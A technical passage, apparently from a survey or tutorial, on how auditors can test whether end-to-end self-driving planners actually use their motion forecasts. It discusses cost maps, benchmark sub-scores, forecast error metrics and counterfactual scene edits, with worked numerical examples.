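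*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward would go undetected even with unlimited data. One family of changes, potential shaping, gives every state $s$ an arbitrary value $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, not the rule penalty. Along a path, the added values cancel except at the two ends. The shaping changes when the reward arrives but not which behaviour is best, much like the cost that moved from 2.5 seconds to 2. Even a complete, error-free ranking of all possible paths would not rule out all of these changes. The planner's training data provides far less information than such a ranking, since it only places the human path above the samples.

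Demonstrations from a perfect driver barely constrain the rewards in places the driver never visits, except that those rewards can't make it attractive to go there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to continuous states and actions, as long as the starting conditions and the dynamics stay fixed. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), but different data can. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, for a special class of rewards, watching two agents who discount the future at different rates determines the reward up to a constant. Skalse and colleagues also expect data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

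They also prove that a reward learned under one set of dynamics can be practically arbitrary under another, which would matter for a car trained on dry roads and driven on ice. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state as well as the current one. The Neural Motion Planner's costs depend only on position and time, so the theorem suggests a possible problem with them but doesn't prove there is one.

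An auditor can still read the cost in every cell of a finished network's costmap. But the theorems imply that two networks can produce the same plans from different costs, so good plans do not confirm that the auditor has interpreted those costs correctly. The theorems also do not address what in the scene produced a given cost. A high cost at a crossing may come from a forecast, from a rule attached to the map, or from a habit of the recorded drivers, who may have slowed at every crossing whether or not anyone was there.

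### Removing the pedestrian

Suppose a planner has three candidates as it approaches a marked crossing, with costs over three time steps:

| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 2 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Brake | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Swerve | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 |

The car brakes because of the 9. That cost may come from a forecast of the path of a pedestrian walking towards the crossing, or from the crossing itself, and the original costmap is the same in both cases. To find out which, the auditor removes the pedestrian from the scene and computes the costs again. If the 9 came from the forecast, it falls to 2, keeping speed now totals 7, and the car keeps its speed. If the 9 came from the crossing, the costs stay the same and the car still brakes.

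A mixed result is also possible. If the pedestrian accounts for only 3 of the 9, keeping speed totals 11 without the pedestrian. The car still brakes, because the choice changes only if the third cost drops below 4, but the gap between the two candidates shrinks from 5 to 2. The auditor should therefore record the totals as well as the chosen path.

Even a fall from 9 to 2 doesn't establish that the network predicted motion, because the network may give a high cost to any crossing with a person standing nearby. Having the pedestrian walk away from the road from the same starting position would help separate the two explanations.

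Even before anyone edits the scene, a patch of high cost that moves across the lane at walking pace from one grid to the next is good evidence of motion prediction, at least in that scene. A fixed rule about the crossing can't explain the movement because it should raise the same cells in every grid, and an arbitrary constant can't because it would raise the whole grid.

### Costs computed from predicted occupancy

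Sadat and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Neural Motion Planner, objected that its planner "might ignore detections or motion forecasts", because separate heads produced them. Their own network, P3, predicts the probability that a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian will occupy each cell at each half-second over the next five seconds. It calculates the safety cost from those probabilities instead of using a free-form cost volume. It also has separate layers for completely hidden road users, which would be needed for the scene with the van.

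For each class of road user and each time step, the safety cost is

$$w\,o + w_v\,o_\lambda\,v$$

where $o$ is the highest occupancy probability in any cell the car would cover, $o_\lambda$ is the same with a safety margin around the car, $v$ is the car's speed, and $w$ and $w_v$ are learned weights. Suppose the weights for pedestrians are 10 and 0.5, both probabilities are 0.8, and the car is moving at 10 metres per second. The cost is then 8 + 4 = 12. If the probabilities fall to 0.1, it drops to 1.5. Other terms with names of their own cover traffic rules, comfort and progress, so the auditor can see how much of a path's total comes from predicted pedestrians.

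Unlike a free-form cost, predicted occupancy has a correct answer, so the auditor can compare it with where people went. But P3's training adjusts the occupancy layers both to match the recording and to give the human driver's path the lowest cost, and the second aim could make the predicted occupancy less accurate. P3 also receives a map, and might predict occupancy on an empty crossing because people were often there in the recordings. In the three-candidate example, the 9 would then come from predicted occupancy even though no pedestrian was visible.

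Casas, Sadat and Urtasun (2021), in *MP3*, address both points. Their network, which drives without a detailed map, first learns to predict the road layout and the occupancy. The engineers then freeze those parts and train only the weights of the cost terms. They did this because training was more stable, but it also means that the planning loss can't distort the occupancy. MP3 predicts which cells are occupied now and how their contents will move, and derives later occupancy from the two. The probability that cell $i$ is occupied at the next time step is

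$$p(O_{t+1,i}) = 1 - \prod_j \left(1 - p(F_{j \to i})\right)$$

where $p(F_{j \to i})$ is the probability that something moves from cell $j$ to cell $i$. Suppose a cell at the kerb contains a pedestrian with probability 0.9, who steps into the lane with probability 0.7, which gives 0.63. A second pedestrian contributes 0.2. The lane cell then has an occupancy of 1 − 0.37 × 0.8, or about 0.70, and without the first pedestrian it would be 0.2. The auditor can trace a high cost back to a cell that is occupied now and check whether anyone is there. Casas and colleagues note that P3's future occupancy doesn't allow this.

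P3 and MP3 both had fewer collisions than the Neural Motion Planner in tests by their own developers. In open-loop tests, P3 collided in 1.78% of cases by five seconds and the Neural Motion Planner in 5.22%. On a different dataset, the figures were 2.07% for MP3 and 5.18% for the Neural Motion Planner. Sadat and colleagues suggest that P3's consistent use of its predictions may explain the difference, but P3 also checks the whole area the car covers and generates its candidates from the lanes, so the comparison doesn't show which of these is responsible. They also made a closer comparison, between P3 and a version of it that plans from forecast trajectories instead of occupancy. In 80 simulated scenes with initially hidden vehicles, P3 collided in 9.8% of runs and the other version in 18.5%.

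MP3 completed 74% of 164 difficult closed-loop scenarios without a failure, while the Neural Motion Planner completed 23%. Much of that gap is unrelated to other road users, because the Neural Motion Planner left the route in 64% of the scenarios and did not receive the turning commands that MP3 did. The distance driven per collision is more relevant. It was 1,037 metres for MP3 and 332 metres for the Neural Motion Planner.

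### Planners with named sub-scores

Many recent planners have no cost grid. They score each candidate path as a whole on several named criteria, most of which come from NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives. NAVSIM simulates the car along its planned path while the other road users move as they did in the recording. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula for the original version of its score:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \cdot \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

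NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *Hydra-MDP*, an early planner of this type, by running the simulation on thousands of candidate paths for every training scene and then training a network to predict each sub-score from sensor data alone. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with 64 candidates that its network, DrivoR, generates for each scene. *From Likelihood to Utility* (2026) increases the number of sub-scores to nine.

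Predicting separate sub-scores seems to help driving as well as inspection. DrivoR reached 90.0 out of 100 on validation data with six sub-scores and 88.2 when it predicted only the overall score. Hydra-MDP's result fell from 83.0 to 80.2 with the same change.

Suppose such a planner gives the constant-speed path past the van an NC of 0.2, a TTC of 0.1 and full marks on the other sub-scores. The total is 0.2 × 7.5 / 12, or about 0.13. The gently braking path has an NC of 0.95, a TTC of 0.9 and a progress score of 0.6, for a total of about 0.75. The auditor can say that the car braked because the planner predicted a collision at constant speed. To predict that correctly, the network must hold some information about where the pedestrian is going. But the sub-score doesn't identify whom the car would hit, or where. DrivoR trains without any labelled boxes, so it has no forecast that the auditor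 could check for this.

The sub-scores' names can also mislead. *FlowR2A* (2026) sets out the NAVSIM definitions, under which a collision counts as at fault if, for example, the ego vehicle runs into something with its front. Many collisions from behind don't count, so a path with a perfect NC may still end with a cyclist hitting the back of the car. TTC extends the ego vehicle's motion at constant velocity for one second from each point on the path and checks for collisions. In the second version of NAVSIM, a plan gets full marks on any criterion for which the human driver scored zero. If engineers train a planner on scores adjusted this way, a high sub-score for obeying traffic lights may only mean that the human also ran the red light.

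The simulation does supply correct values for these sub-scores, so an auditor can check each one on recordings held out of training, and should include rejected candidates. A high benchmark score for the chosen paths doesn't show that the sub-scores are accurate, because the planner can choose well with inaccurate ones as long as the best path ranks first. Accuracy on one dataset may also not carry over to another. DrivoR scored 93.7 on NAVSIM, close to the human drivers' 94.8, but in closed-loop tests on HUGSIM, for which it had no extra training, it completed only about half of the route on average, which was still the best result among the four networks compared.

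The way a planner combines its sub-scores can bring back an unexplained preference. Hydra-MDP adds a score for similarity to human driving, with a weight of 0.01 to 0.1, while the weight for NC is between 0.1 and 1. Because the planner takes the logarithms of the scores, the similarity score can matter despite its small weight. With weights of 0.1 and 0.5, scoring 1,000 times lower on similarity reduces a path's total by 0.69, whereas halving its NC reduces it by 0.35. Similarity to human driving could therefore outweigh a substantial predicted risk. In DrivoR, engineers can change the weights after training, and a more cautious setting improved safety and comfort but reduced progress. The auditor needs to know which weights were used on the drive in question.

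*Mosaic* (2026), which combines rule-based and learned planners, calculates its sub-scores with explicit rules instead of a network. Its collision score depends on how far the ego vehicle's box would overlap another road user's box at each simulated time step. Its time-to-collision score covers up to three seconds ahead, so it measures a different quantity from NAVSIM's score of the same name. Before scoring starts, a separate check removes any path with an at-fault collision in the first two seconds, and an auditor has to log that step too. Anyone with the boxes and the candidate paths can recalculate the scores by hand. If the car fails to brake because a box was in the wrong place, the auditor can trace the error to the predicted position.

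## Scoring waypoints and forecasts

Many end-to-end networks have neither a cost volume nor sub-scores, so the auditor has only the planned waypoints and the forecasts. Anyone with a recording can measure how far these were from what happened, but interpreting the result is harder.

### Early braking and its simpler causes

In the van scene, the waypoints of the gently braking plan get closer together from the start, while the pedestrian is still behind the van. A network that anticipated the crossing would produce this plan, but so would one that slows beside every parked van or one that continues the braking the recorded driver had already begun. Early braking is evidence of anticipation only once the auditor has excluded causes like these. An easy first check is to collect recorded frames with a parked van and nobody behind it, in which the car has the same speed and acceleration, and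 see whether the waypoints are just as close together.

A network sometimes learns early braking from its training examples. Many networks for CARLA learn from an expert program that reads the simulator's internal data. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEAD* that such experts react to hidden road users, so the network learns from braking that has no visible cause. Their replacement expert ignores road users that the cameras can't pick up and brakes when a visible hazard is nearby, relying less on exact speeds. Training the same network on the new expert's driving raised its score on Longest6, a set of long CARLA routes, from 22.51 to 34.05. However, the retrained network's early braking is weaker evidence that it predicts motion, since the expert often braked just because something was close.

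### Plans based on the car's own motion

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can plan without any view of the road. Their small network, Ego-MLP, receives only the ego vehicle's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a driving command such as "turn left". They scored it open-loop on nuScenes against UniAD and VAD, using the same scoring code for all, and averaged the results over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

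| Planner | Distance from the human path (m) | Collision rate (%) | Plans crossing the road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD, with the ego vehicle's state | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, with the ego vehicle's state | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD, without it | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| VAD, without it | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |

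The full networks match Ego-MLP on distance and collisions only when they also receive the ego vehicle's state. Similarly, in earlier work, the ego-motion baseline stayed closer to the human path than the Neural Motion Planner did. This is largely because the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, and keeping the current speed is usually right.

Li and colleagues added the last column, the share of plans that cross the road edge, because the two usual measures barely penalise a plan that leaves the road. In their tests, UniAD's optimiser raised that share from 1.72% to 7.83%, although it lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%. The drop in collisions is contrary to what Weng and colleagues measured.

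Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank camera images. Its object detection score fell to zero, but its average distance from the human path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the cameras working and halved the speed reported to VAD, the distance rose to 3.19 metres. They conclude that the plans depend mainly on the ego vehicle's state. But the blank images also raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the cameras probably mattered in a small number of scenes, which are the ones an audit is meant to examine.

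NAVSIM excludes the easiest scenes for this reason, and a planner like Ego-MLP scores only 66.4 there. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found another way to score well without seeing the traffic. They replaced DrivoR's camera features with features stored on up to ten earlier drives past the same spot, then fine-tuned the planner on them. The stored features reflect the road layout and how busy the place usually is, but not which road users are there now. The network scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 when it used cameras.

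In most of the examined scenes where the version of DrivoR without cameras stopped at a crossing or a red light, the ego vehicle's state already contained a braking signal when the plan began, so the network only had to keep braking. In Bench2Drive, every route starts from a standstill, so the network has no such signal to continue, and it scored 34.7, compared with 61.0 with cameras. It still completed all five routes in which another vehicle merges from a motorway slip road, because it had learned to slow down at the merge. An auditor who watched only those five routes would have seen the network brake in time for a vehicle it could not detect. The experiment shows that a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that a network reacts to traffic. It doesn't prove that the ordinary DrivoR makes no use of its cameras, because the version without them had extra training.

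The training method seems to affect how much a planner relies on the ego vehicle's own motion. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports closed-loop results on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Adding the ego vehicle's state lowered the score of one imitation-trained planner from 61.25 to 54.76, but raised the score of a planner trained by closed-loop reinforcement learning from 78.79 to 90.38. A likely reason is that repeating the current speed works much less well when training includes the resulting collisions.

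### Steering towards the route

A car may also move sideways for reasons unrelated to traffic. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) studied networks that receive target points, which mark the route in CARLA with map positions in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart. They trained TransFuser, a network that combines camera and lidar data, once with target points and once with commands such as "turn right". It completed 84% of the route on average with target points and 56% with commands. When they forced the car out of its lane, the waypoints bent towards the nearest target point. This usually brought the car back to the middle of the lane, but if the point lay beyond a turn, the car cut the corner.

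So if the ego vehicle steers away from the van as the pedestrian approaches, the auditor should check where the next target point was. A different decoder reduced the corner-cutting, but later planners still have the bias towards target points. Nguyen and colleagues' network had stronger scene features, but it still steered hard towards a target point in the next lane regardless of hazards, including in clear weather and light traffic. They weakened the effect by combining the target point with the perception features earlier in the network and by supplying three points instead of one. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a newer type of planner also depends strongly on the target point.

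*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) shows that Bench2Drive's default controller does not always steer by the network's waypoints. The controller compares the angle towards the waypoints with the angle towards the target point, and uses the target-point angle whenever it is smaller or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios it does so in more than half of all frames. This can remove a sharp swerve that the network planned around an obstacle, and it can keep a car with bad waypoints on the road.

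They switched the override off and repeated ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's hardly changed (52.37 to 52.49). A baseline with no sensor input, which drives at a constant 5 metres per second towards the target points, scored 48.57. An auditor therefore has to log the waypoints as well as the path the car took. Anyone comparing versions of UniAD in Bench2Drive, as Ji and colleagues did when they removed its modules, also needs to know which controller was running. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues mention in passing that UniAD predicts well but its planning head makes little use of the prediction features. They give no measurements, so this claim still needs to be tested.

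### Slowing down as a compromise

TransFuser learned from an expert program whose target speed is always 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h. Jaeger and colleagues plotted the speeds implied by TransFuser's waypoints and found that they covered the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h. The network has to output a single set of waypoints even when several futures are possible, and its output falls somewhere between them. Approaching a green light, for example, it slowed to 20.5 km/h because the light might turn red.

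If 70% of similar recordings continue at 29 km/h and 30% stop, the single speed with the lowest expected squared error is 0.7 × 29 + 0.3 × 0 = 20.3 km/h. Many networks train on absolute error instead. The median, 29 km/h, would minimize that error, but TransFuser still produced in-between speeds. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) describes why such averages are dangerous for steering, where a path halfway between two good ones may be unsafe.

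A compromise between possible speeds is often useful. Jaeger and colleagues trained a version of the network that outputs a path and a separate probability for each target speed. When the car used the most probable speed, it hit other vehicles 1.25 times per kilometre. When it used the probability-weighted average of the speeds, the rate was 0.83, close to the 0.70 with the original waypoints. They also show the original network slowing when a cyclist might cut in, early enough to stop when the cyclist does. To do this, the network must recognise a kind of scene in which drivers sometimes stop, but it need not forecast that this particular cyclist will cut in.

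This explanation is less likely to apply to newer planners. UniAD and VAD output one plan, but *WPT* (2025) describes a shift towards planners that represent several, such as Hydra-MDP. A planner that chooses among separate candidates picks an intermediate speed only if that candidate scores best. The auditor should still check for averaging after that choice. Jaeger and colleagues kept the weighted average in their improved network, TransFuser++, but the auditor can read its speed probabilities and easily recognise a 20 km/h plan that averages a probable 29 km/h and a possible 0 km/h.

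### Average error, final error and misses

The standard scores for a forecast measure its distance from the road user's recorded path. With forecast positions $\hat{x}_t$ and true positions $x_t$ at $T$ time steps, *DeepUrban* (2026) gives the usual definitions of average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE):

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{x}_T - x_T \rVert$$

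Suppose the pedestrian walks at 1.5 metres per second, reaches the edge of the lane after 1.5 seconds and keeps going. One forecast has the pedestrian stop at the edge. It is exact for the first three half-second steps and then off by 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 metres, so its ADE is 0.75 metres. Another has the pedestrian cross at the right time but 0.75 metres further along the street, so its ADE is also 0.75 metres. A planner that relied on the first forecast would drive on, and one that relied on the second would brake.

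Averaging over road users hides even more. If a network's forecasts are off by 0.2 metres for nine vehicles and by 4 metres for one that cuts in, its average error is (9 × 0.2 + 4) / 10 = 0.58 metres. A network that is off by 0.6 metres for all ten has a slightly worse average, although it forecasts the dangerous vehicle far better.

The miss rate, which is the share of forecasts further from the truth than a fixed limit, distinguishes these two networks. *CAMNet* (2025) sets the limit at 2 metres. If the errors above are final errors, the first network misses 10% of the time and the second never does. But a fixed limit can pass errors that matter. At 2.5 seconds, when the ego vehicle would reach the crossing point, the forecast that leaves the pedestrian at the edge of the lane is wrong by 1.5 metres, yet it counts as a hit. An auditor should therefore report errors separately for important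 events, such as cut-ins and people stepping out, and list the worst cases individually.

### Several forecasts for one future

When a network outputs several alternative forecasts for a road user, often six, best-of-k scoring uses only the one closest to what happened. The resulting scores are called minADE and minFDE. Suppose a network gives a 95% probability that a pedestrian will wait at the edge of the lane and a 5% probability that the pedestrian will step out, and the pedestrian steps out exactly as in the second forecast. Both scores are then zero, the best possible, even though the network gave the crossing a very low probability.

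*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) objects that nobody can pick out the best alternative while driving, because the true future isn't known yet. It reports the average error over 20 sampled forecasts instead. But if a network sensibly forecasts both that a pedestrian waits and that they step out, whichever doesn't happen always worsens its score.

Another score, brier-minFDE, still uses the final error of the best alternative but adds $(1-p)^2$ to penalize a low probability, where $p$ is the probability given to that alternative. The forecast that gave it 5% gets a penalty of 0.90, and one that gave it 70% would get 0.09.

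One pedestrian isn't enough to show whether 5% was too low, because unlikely events do happen. The auditor needs to test calibration, which means checking whether events happen as often as forecast. Of 1,000 pedestrians given a 5% probability of stepping out, about 50 should do so. If 200 do, the network badly understates the risk. The forecasts also need to distinguish between pedestrians. If 5% of all people at the roadside step out, a network that gives everyone 5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify who will. The probability has to rise for the people who do step out, early enough for the car to brake.

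*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that scoring each road user separately doesn't assess whether the predicted scene as a whole is consistent. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow gap, and the network predicts "go" and "wait" as alternatives for each. Best-of-two scoring counts a correct prediction for both drivers, even if the network's most probable scene has both entering the gap at once.

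A car may need to respond to an event even when a well-calibrated forecast gives it only a 5% chance. Suppose a pedestrian has a 5% chance of stepping out. Driving on has a cost of 100 if they do and 0 if they don't, while braking has a cost of 6 either way. A planner that uses only the most probable forecast compares 0 with 6 and drives on. One that weights by probability compares 5 with 6 and also drives on. One that assumes the worst compares 100 with 6 and brakes. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) tested these rules and warns that the first two can give too little weight to unlikely but dangerous futures, while always assuming the worst can be too cautious. The best results came from assuming the worst early in the plan and weighting by probability later. An auditor who finds a correct 5% forecast and a car that drove on should therefore check whether the planner uses the forecasts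 and, if so, which rule it applies.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

If the forecast error for the vehicle cutting in counted five times as much as the others, the first of the two networks above would score (1.8 + 20) / 10 = 2.18 and the second (5.4 + 3) / 10 = 0.84, which reverses their order. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, proposed a way to calculate such weights. They first learn a cost function $c$ from human driving, with terms for lane position, progress, effort and closeness to others. Then they compute how strongly the cost changes when the forecast position of each road user shifts slightly, and turn this sensitivity into a weight $f$:

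$$\text{PI-ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N} f\big(a, |\nabla_{\hat{s}}\, c|\big)\cdot \text{ADE}_a$$

Here $N$ is the number of road users, $\hat{s}$ stands for their forecast positions, and PI for "planning-informed".

Two forecasts in a simulated head-on encounter have the same average displacement error (ADE) of 0.075. The first has the other vehicle veer into the ego vehicle's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90. The second has it steer away and has a sensitivity of 0.21. The sensitivity for the vehicle's true path is 0.57. The weight in this example is 1 plus any amount by which the forecast's sensitivity exceeds the true path's, so the first forecast's error is multiplied by 1.33 and the second's by 1.

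That choice of weight penalises false alarms. The forecast in which the vehicle steers away is the more dangerous mistake, because it would give a planner too little reason to avoid the vehicle, but this forecast gets no extra weight. An auditor looking for missed hazards should use the sensitivity at the true path, or the difference in either direction. The second option weights the two errors almost equally (1.33 and 1.36).

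In the cost function learned on nuScenes, the weight for how close other road users are now was 11.87, and the weight for how close they are forecast to come was 0.24. Including forecasts brought the function's paths slightly closer to the human ones, but the penalty for getting close to others came mostly from their present positions. Ivanovic and Pavone avoid tying the score to one planner so that they can compare different forecasters fairly. This limits the score's use in an audit, because the weights show which errors would matter to a typical human driver, not which ones affect the network under test.

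Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, ran 9,059 real-world scenarios and found only a weak relationship between a forecaster's ADE and how well the car then drove. Their score uses a classifier to estimate how critical a scene is. It depends mainly on accuracy in simple scenes and on the spread of the alternative forecasts in critical ones. They report that the score tracks driving performance better than error alone.

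However, spread is an imperfect substitute for covering the right possibilities. Da and colleagues measure it as the area of an ellipse around the forecast positions. If the car ahead might either brake or carry on in its lane, those positions lie along a line and the ellipse has almost no area, even though which one the car does could decide whether there is a crash. Their experiments also use planners that take the forecasts as input, so the result doesn't apply to a network like PARA-Drive.

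### Comparing the plan with the forecast

All these forecast scores require a record of what happened next, but an auditor can compare the plan with the forecast without one. Suppose that at two seconds the planned waypoint is (12.0, 0.0), in metres ahead and to the left, and the forecast for another car at the same time is (12.5, 0.3). The distance between them is √(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.58 metres. These points are the centres of the two cars, so the cars would largely overlap, which means the plan conflicts with the network's own forecast.

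For the check to be usable, both outputs must use the same coordinates and the same clock, and the program should compare the outlines of the road users, not just their centres. It also has to fill in the motion between time steps. At 10 metres per second, a car 4.5 metres long occupies the space from 17.75 to 22.25 metres at two seconds and from 22.75 to 27.25 metres half a second later. A check at only those two moments would miss a pedestrian standing at 22.5 metres. If there are several forecasts for one road user, the auditor should check each and record its probability, because a conflict with a forecast given a 5% probability means something different from a conflict with the most likely one.

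If the plan and the forecast contradict each other, they can't both come true without a collision, and no later step made them consistent. Either head can fail on its own, so the contradiction doesn't show which is wrong. The forecast may also leave out the other driver's reaction. As *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) explains, benchmarks usually evaluate forecasts made independently of the ego vehicle's plan. When the ego vehicle merges, the driver behind may brake to let it in, but a forecast made without the plan would show a collision. A missing reaction is a less plausible explanation for a conflict with a pedestrian already in the lane.

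*CoSel* (2026) chooses between plans with a related test, which checks each plan against the predicted motion of every road user, once with the car carrying on and once with it braking to a standstill. The predictions come from a separate program that also receives reports from roadside sensors and other vehicles, so a conflict with them doesn't show that the planning network contradicts itself. Adding the braking case to an audit would still be useful, because a contradiction is more urgent when the car can no longer stop in time. Engineers can also run the comparison as a monitor while the car drives.

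A plan can agree with a forecast without depending on it, as in the invented network with two features. Recorded road users almost never collide, so two separate heads that each imitate the recordings well will agree nearly all the time. SparseDrive rejects plans that conflict with its forecasts, so this filter accounts for some of the agreement there.

The rate of agreement also depends heavily on how many scenes could have produced a conflict. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 scenes and finds that the plan contradicts the forecasts in 15, or 1.5%. Suppose also that a car continuing at constant speed would have conflicted with the forecasts in only 20 scenes, including those 15. The network then failed to adjust its plan in 75% of the scenes where its forecasts required a change.

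## Testing from outside whether the plan uses the forecasts

A plan and a forecast can agree in every recorded scene even if the plan doesn't use the forecast. To find out whether the plan depends on what other road users are about to do, the auditor has to change something and see what happens to the plan. An auditor who can't inspect the network's hidden features can edit the scene, or replace the network's planner with a simple one that reads the same forecasts. Both tests need only the network's inputs and readable outputs.

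### Editing one road user

The auditor runs the network on a scene, then adds, removes, slows or redirects one road user and runs it again with every other input unchanged. In the van scene, the auditor might turn the pedestrian to walk along the pavement instead of towards the road. The pedestrian's forecast path should then stay out of the lane. If the car was going to brake gently because of the pedestrian, its waypoint at two seconds should move from 15 metres ahead to about 20.

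There are four possible outcomes:

| Forecast | Plan | What this suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The plan depends on this road user | The plan reacted to a flaw in the edited image |
| Changes | Stays the same | The plan doesn't use information that the network has | The edit called for no response, or something else required the same plan |
| Stays the same | Changes | The plan uses information that the forecast leaves out | The plan reacted to a flaw in the edited image |
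| Stays the same | Stays the same | The network missed the change | The edit failed |

Editing a road user in the input can change both the forecast and the plan even if the plan doesn't use the forecast. In PARA-Drive, for example, the edit can affect both through their shared features. The auditor still needs the computation graph to tell whether the road user could affect the plan through the forecast.

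The change in the plan may also be too small to help. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested UniAD in a closed-loop simulation with aggressive cars around it. In one scenario, UniAD's planned path began to shift out of the way, but the car still crashed.

The auditor should decide beforehand what counts as a change in the plan. Some planners start from random numbers, so their plans differ slightly between runs of the same scene. Fixing the random seed removes this variation. Otherwise the auditor can run the unedited scene several times and count only changes larger than the differences between those runs.

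Suppose an auditor makes 200 edits and gets these results:

| | Plan changes | Plan stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast changes | 120 | 50 |
| Forecast stays the same | 10 | 20 |

The forecast changed in 170 of the 200 edited cases, and in 50 of those 170 (29%) the plan did not. Dividing the 50 by all 200 would give 25%, which understates the problem because it includes 30 cases where the forecast doesn't show that the network detected the edit. In 20 of those 30, the plan didn't change either. These 20 cases aren't evidence against the planner, but they matter for safety because a car can't brake for a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

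The auditor should then look at the 50 cases one by one. If a car in front was already forcing the ego vehicle to brake in 15 of them, the plan did not need to change in those cases, and excluding them lowers the rate to 35 out of 155, or 23%.

### Choosing edits that call for a response

If the forecast changes and the plan doesn't, that is a fault only if a competent driver would have changed the plan. When a car on the far side of a dual carriageway slows down, for example, the forecast should change and the plan shouldn't. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into real driving scenes, therefore specifies in advance where the hazard has to be and which responses are acceptable. A review step rejects edits where the right action is unclear.

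As with the costmap, removing a pedestrian can't show whether the network predicts the pedestrian's motion or just slows for anyone near the kerb. Making the pedestrian move more slowly or in a different direction is a better test, but it takes more work because the auditor has to edit several consecutive frames consistently.

An edit can leave the plan unchanged because two road users each require the same response. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car waiting to turn left while two others approach. Removing either one alone doesn't change the plan, because the other still blocks the turn, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that both are irrelevant. The same thing happens in the van scene if a car ahead brakes just as the pedestrian approaches.

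Their remedy is to start with an empty road and add one object at a time. They tested it on Autoware, an open-source modular driving system, by passing object data directly to its planner. A car turning across the ego vehicle's path shifted the plan by 6.1 metres on average, while one that stopped to give way didn't shift it. For an end-to-end network, the auditor would have to produce images of the emptied street, which is a much larger edit than removing one car. Adding objects one at a time also misses combined effects, such as a gap between two cars that is too small to merge into. Removing road users one at a time and then in pairs is a reasonable compromise.

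The ego vehicle's recorded motion can also hide an effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) replaces the front camera image with an edited one and keeps the car's past motion and intended route fixed, which isolates the effect of the image. But if the human driver had already started braking for a pedestrian, the network may continue that braking regardless of the edit. The auditor can avoid this by choosing frames from before the driver reacted.

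### Deleting road users from recorded tracks

Some edits should leave the predicted path unchanged. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested forecasting models with such edits. Five people reviewed each scene in the validation set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every road user that influenced the recording car. The researchers counted a road user as causal if at least one person marked it, and on average 13% of road users were causal. They then deleted the non-causal road users and had three types of model predict the recording car's path again.

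The average error hardly changed, rising from 0.376 to 0.395 metres for the MultiPath++ model. This average understated the changes in individual scenes because the error rose in some and fell in others. The typical change in a single scene, up or down, was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across all the models tested, it was between 25% and 38%. An auditor should therefore measure how far each output moved before averaging.

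The number of road users deleted also mattered. Deleting the causal ones changed the error by an average of 0.145 metres across the models. Deleting the same number of non-causal ones changed it by 0.051 metres, so the models did respond more to the causal road users. Deleting all the non-causal ones, who were far more numerous, changed it by 0.131 metres.

Removing the causal road users reduced MultiPath++'s error in 42.7% of scenes. This is hard to interpret because the recorded path was partly a response to those road users, so it was no longer a reliable correct answer once they were removed. Comparing the predictions before and after the edit avoids this problem. Roelofs and colleagues also did this, by measuring how much the two sets of predicted paths overlapped.

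They suggest several reasons why irrelevant road users had an effect. Scenes with few road users may have been rare in training, so the models had little experience of them. Some models also seem to use other vehicles to work out where the road is, although they receive a map. After a deletion, some predicted paths no longer followed the road layout. These models take recorded tracks and a map as input and don't have to drive, so the percentages don't apply to a network that plans from camera images.

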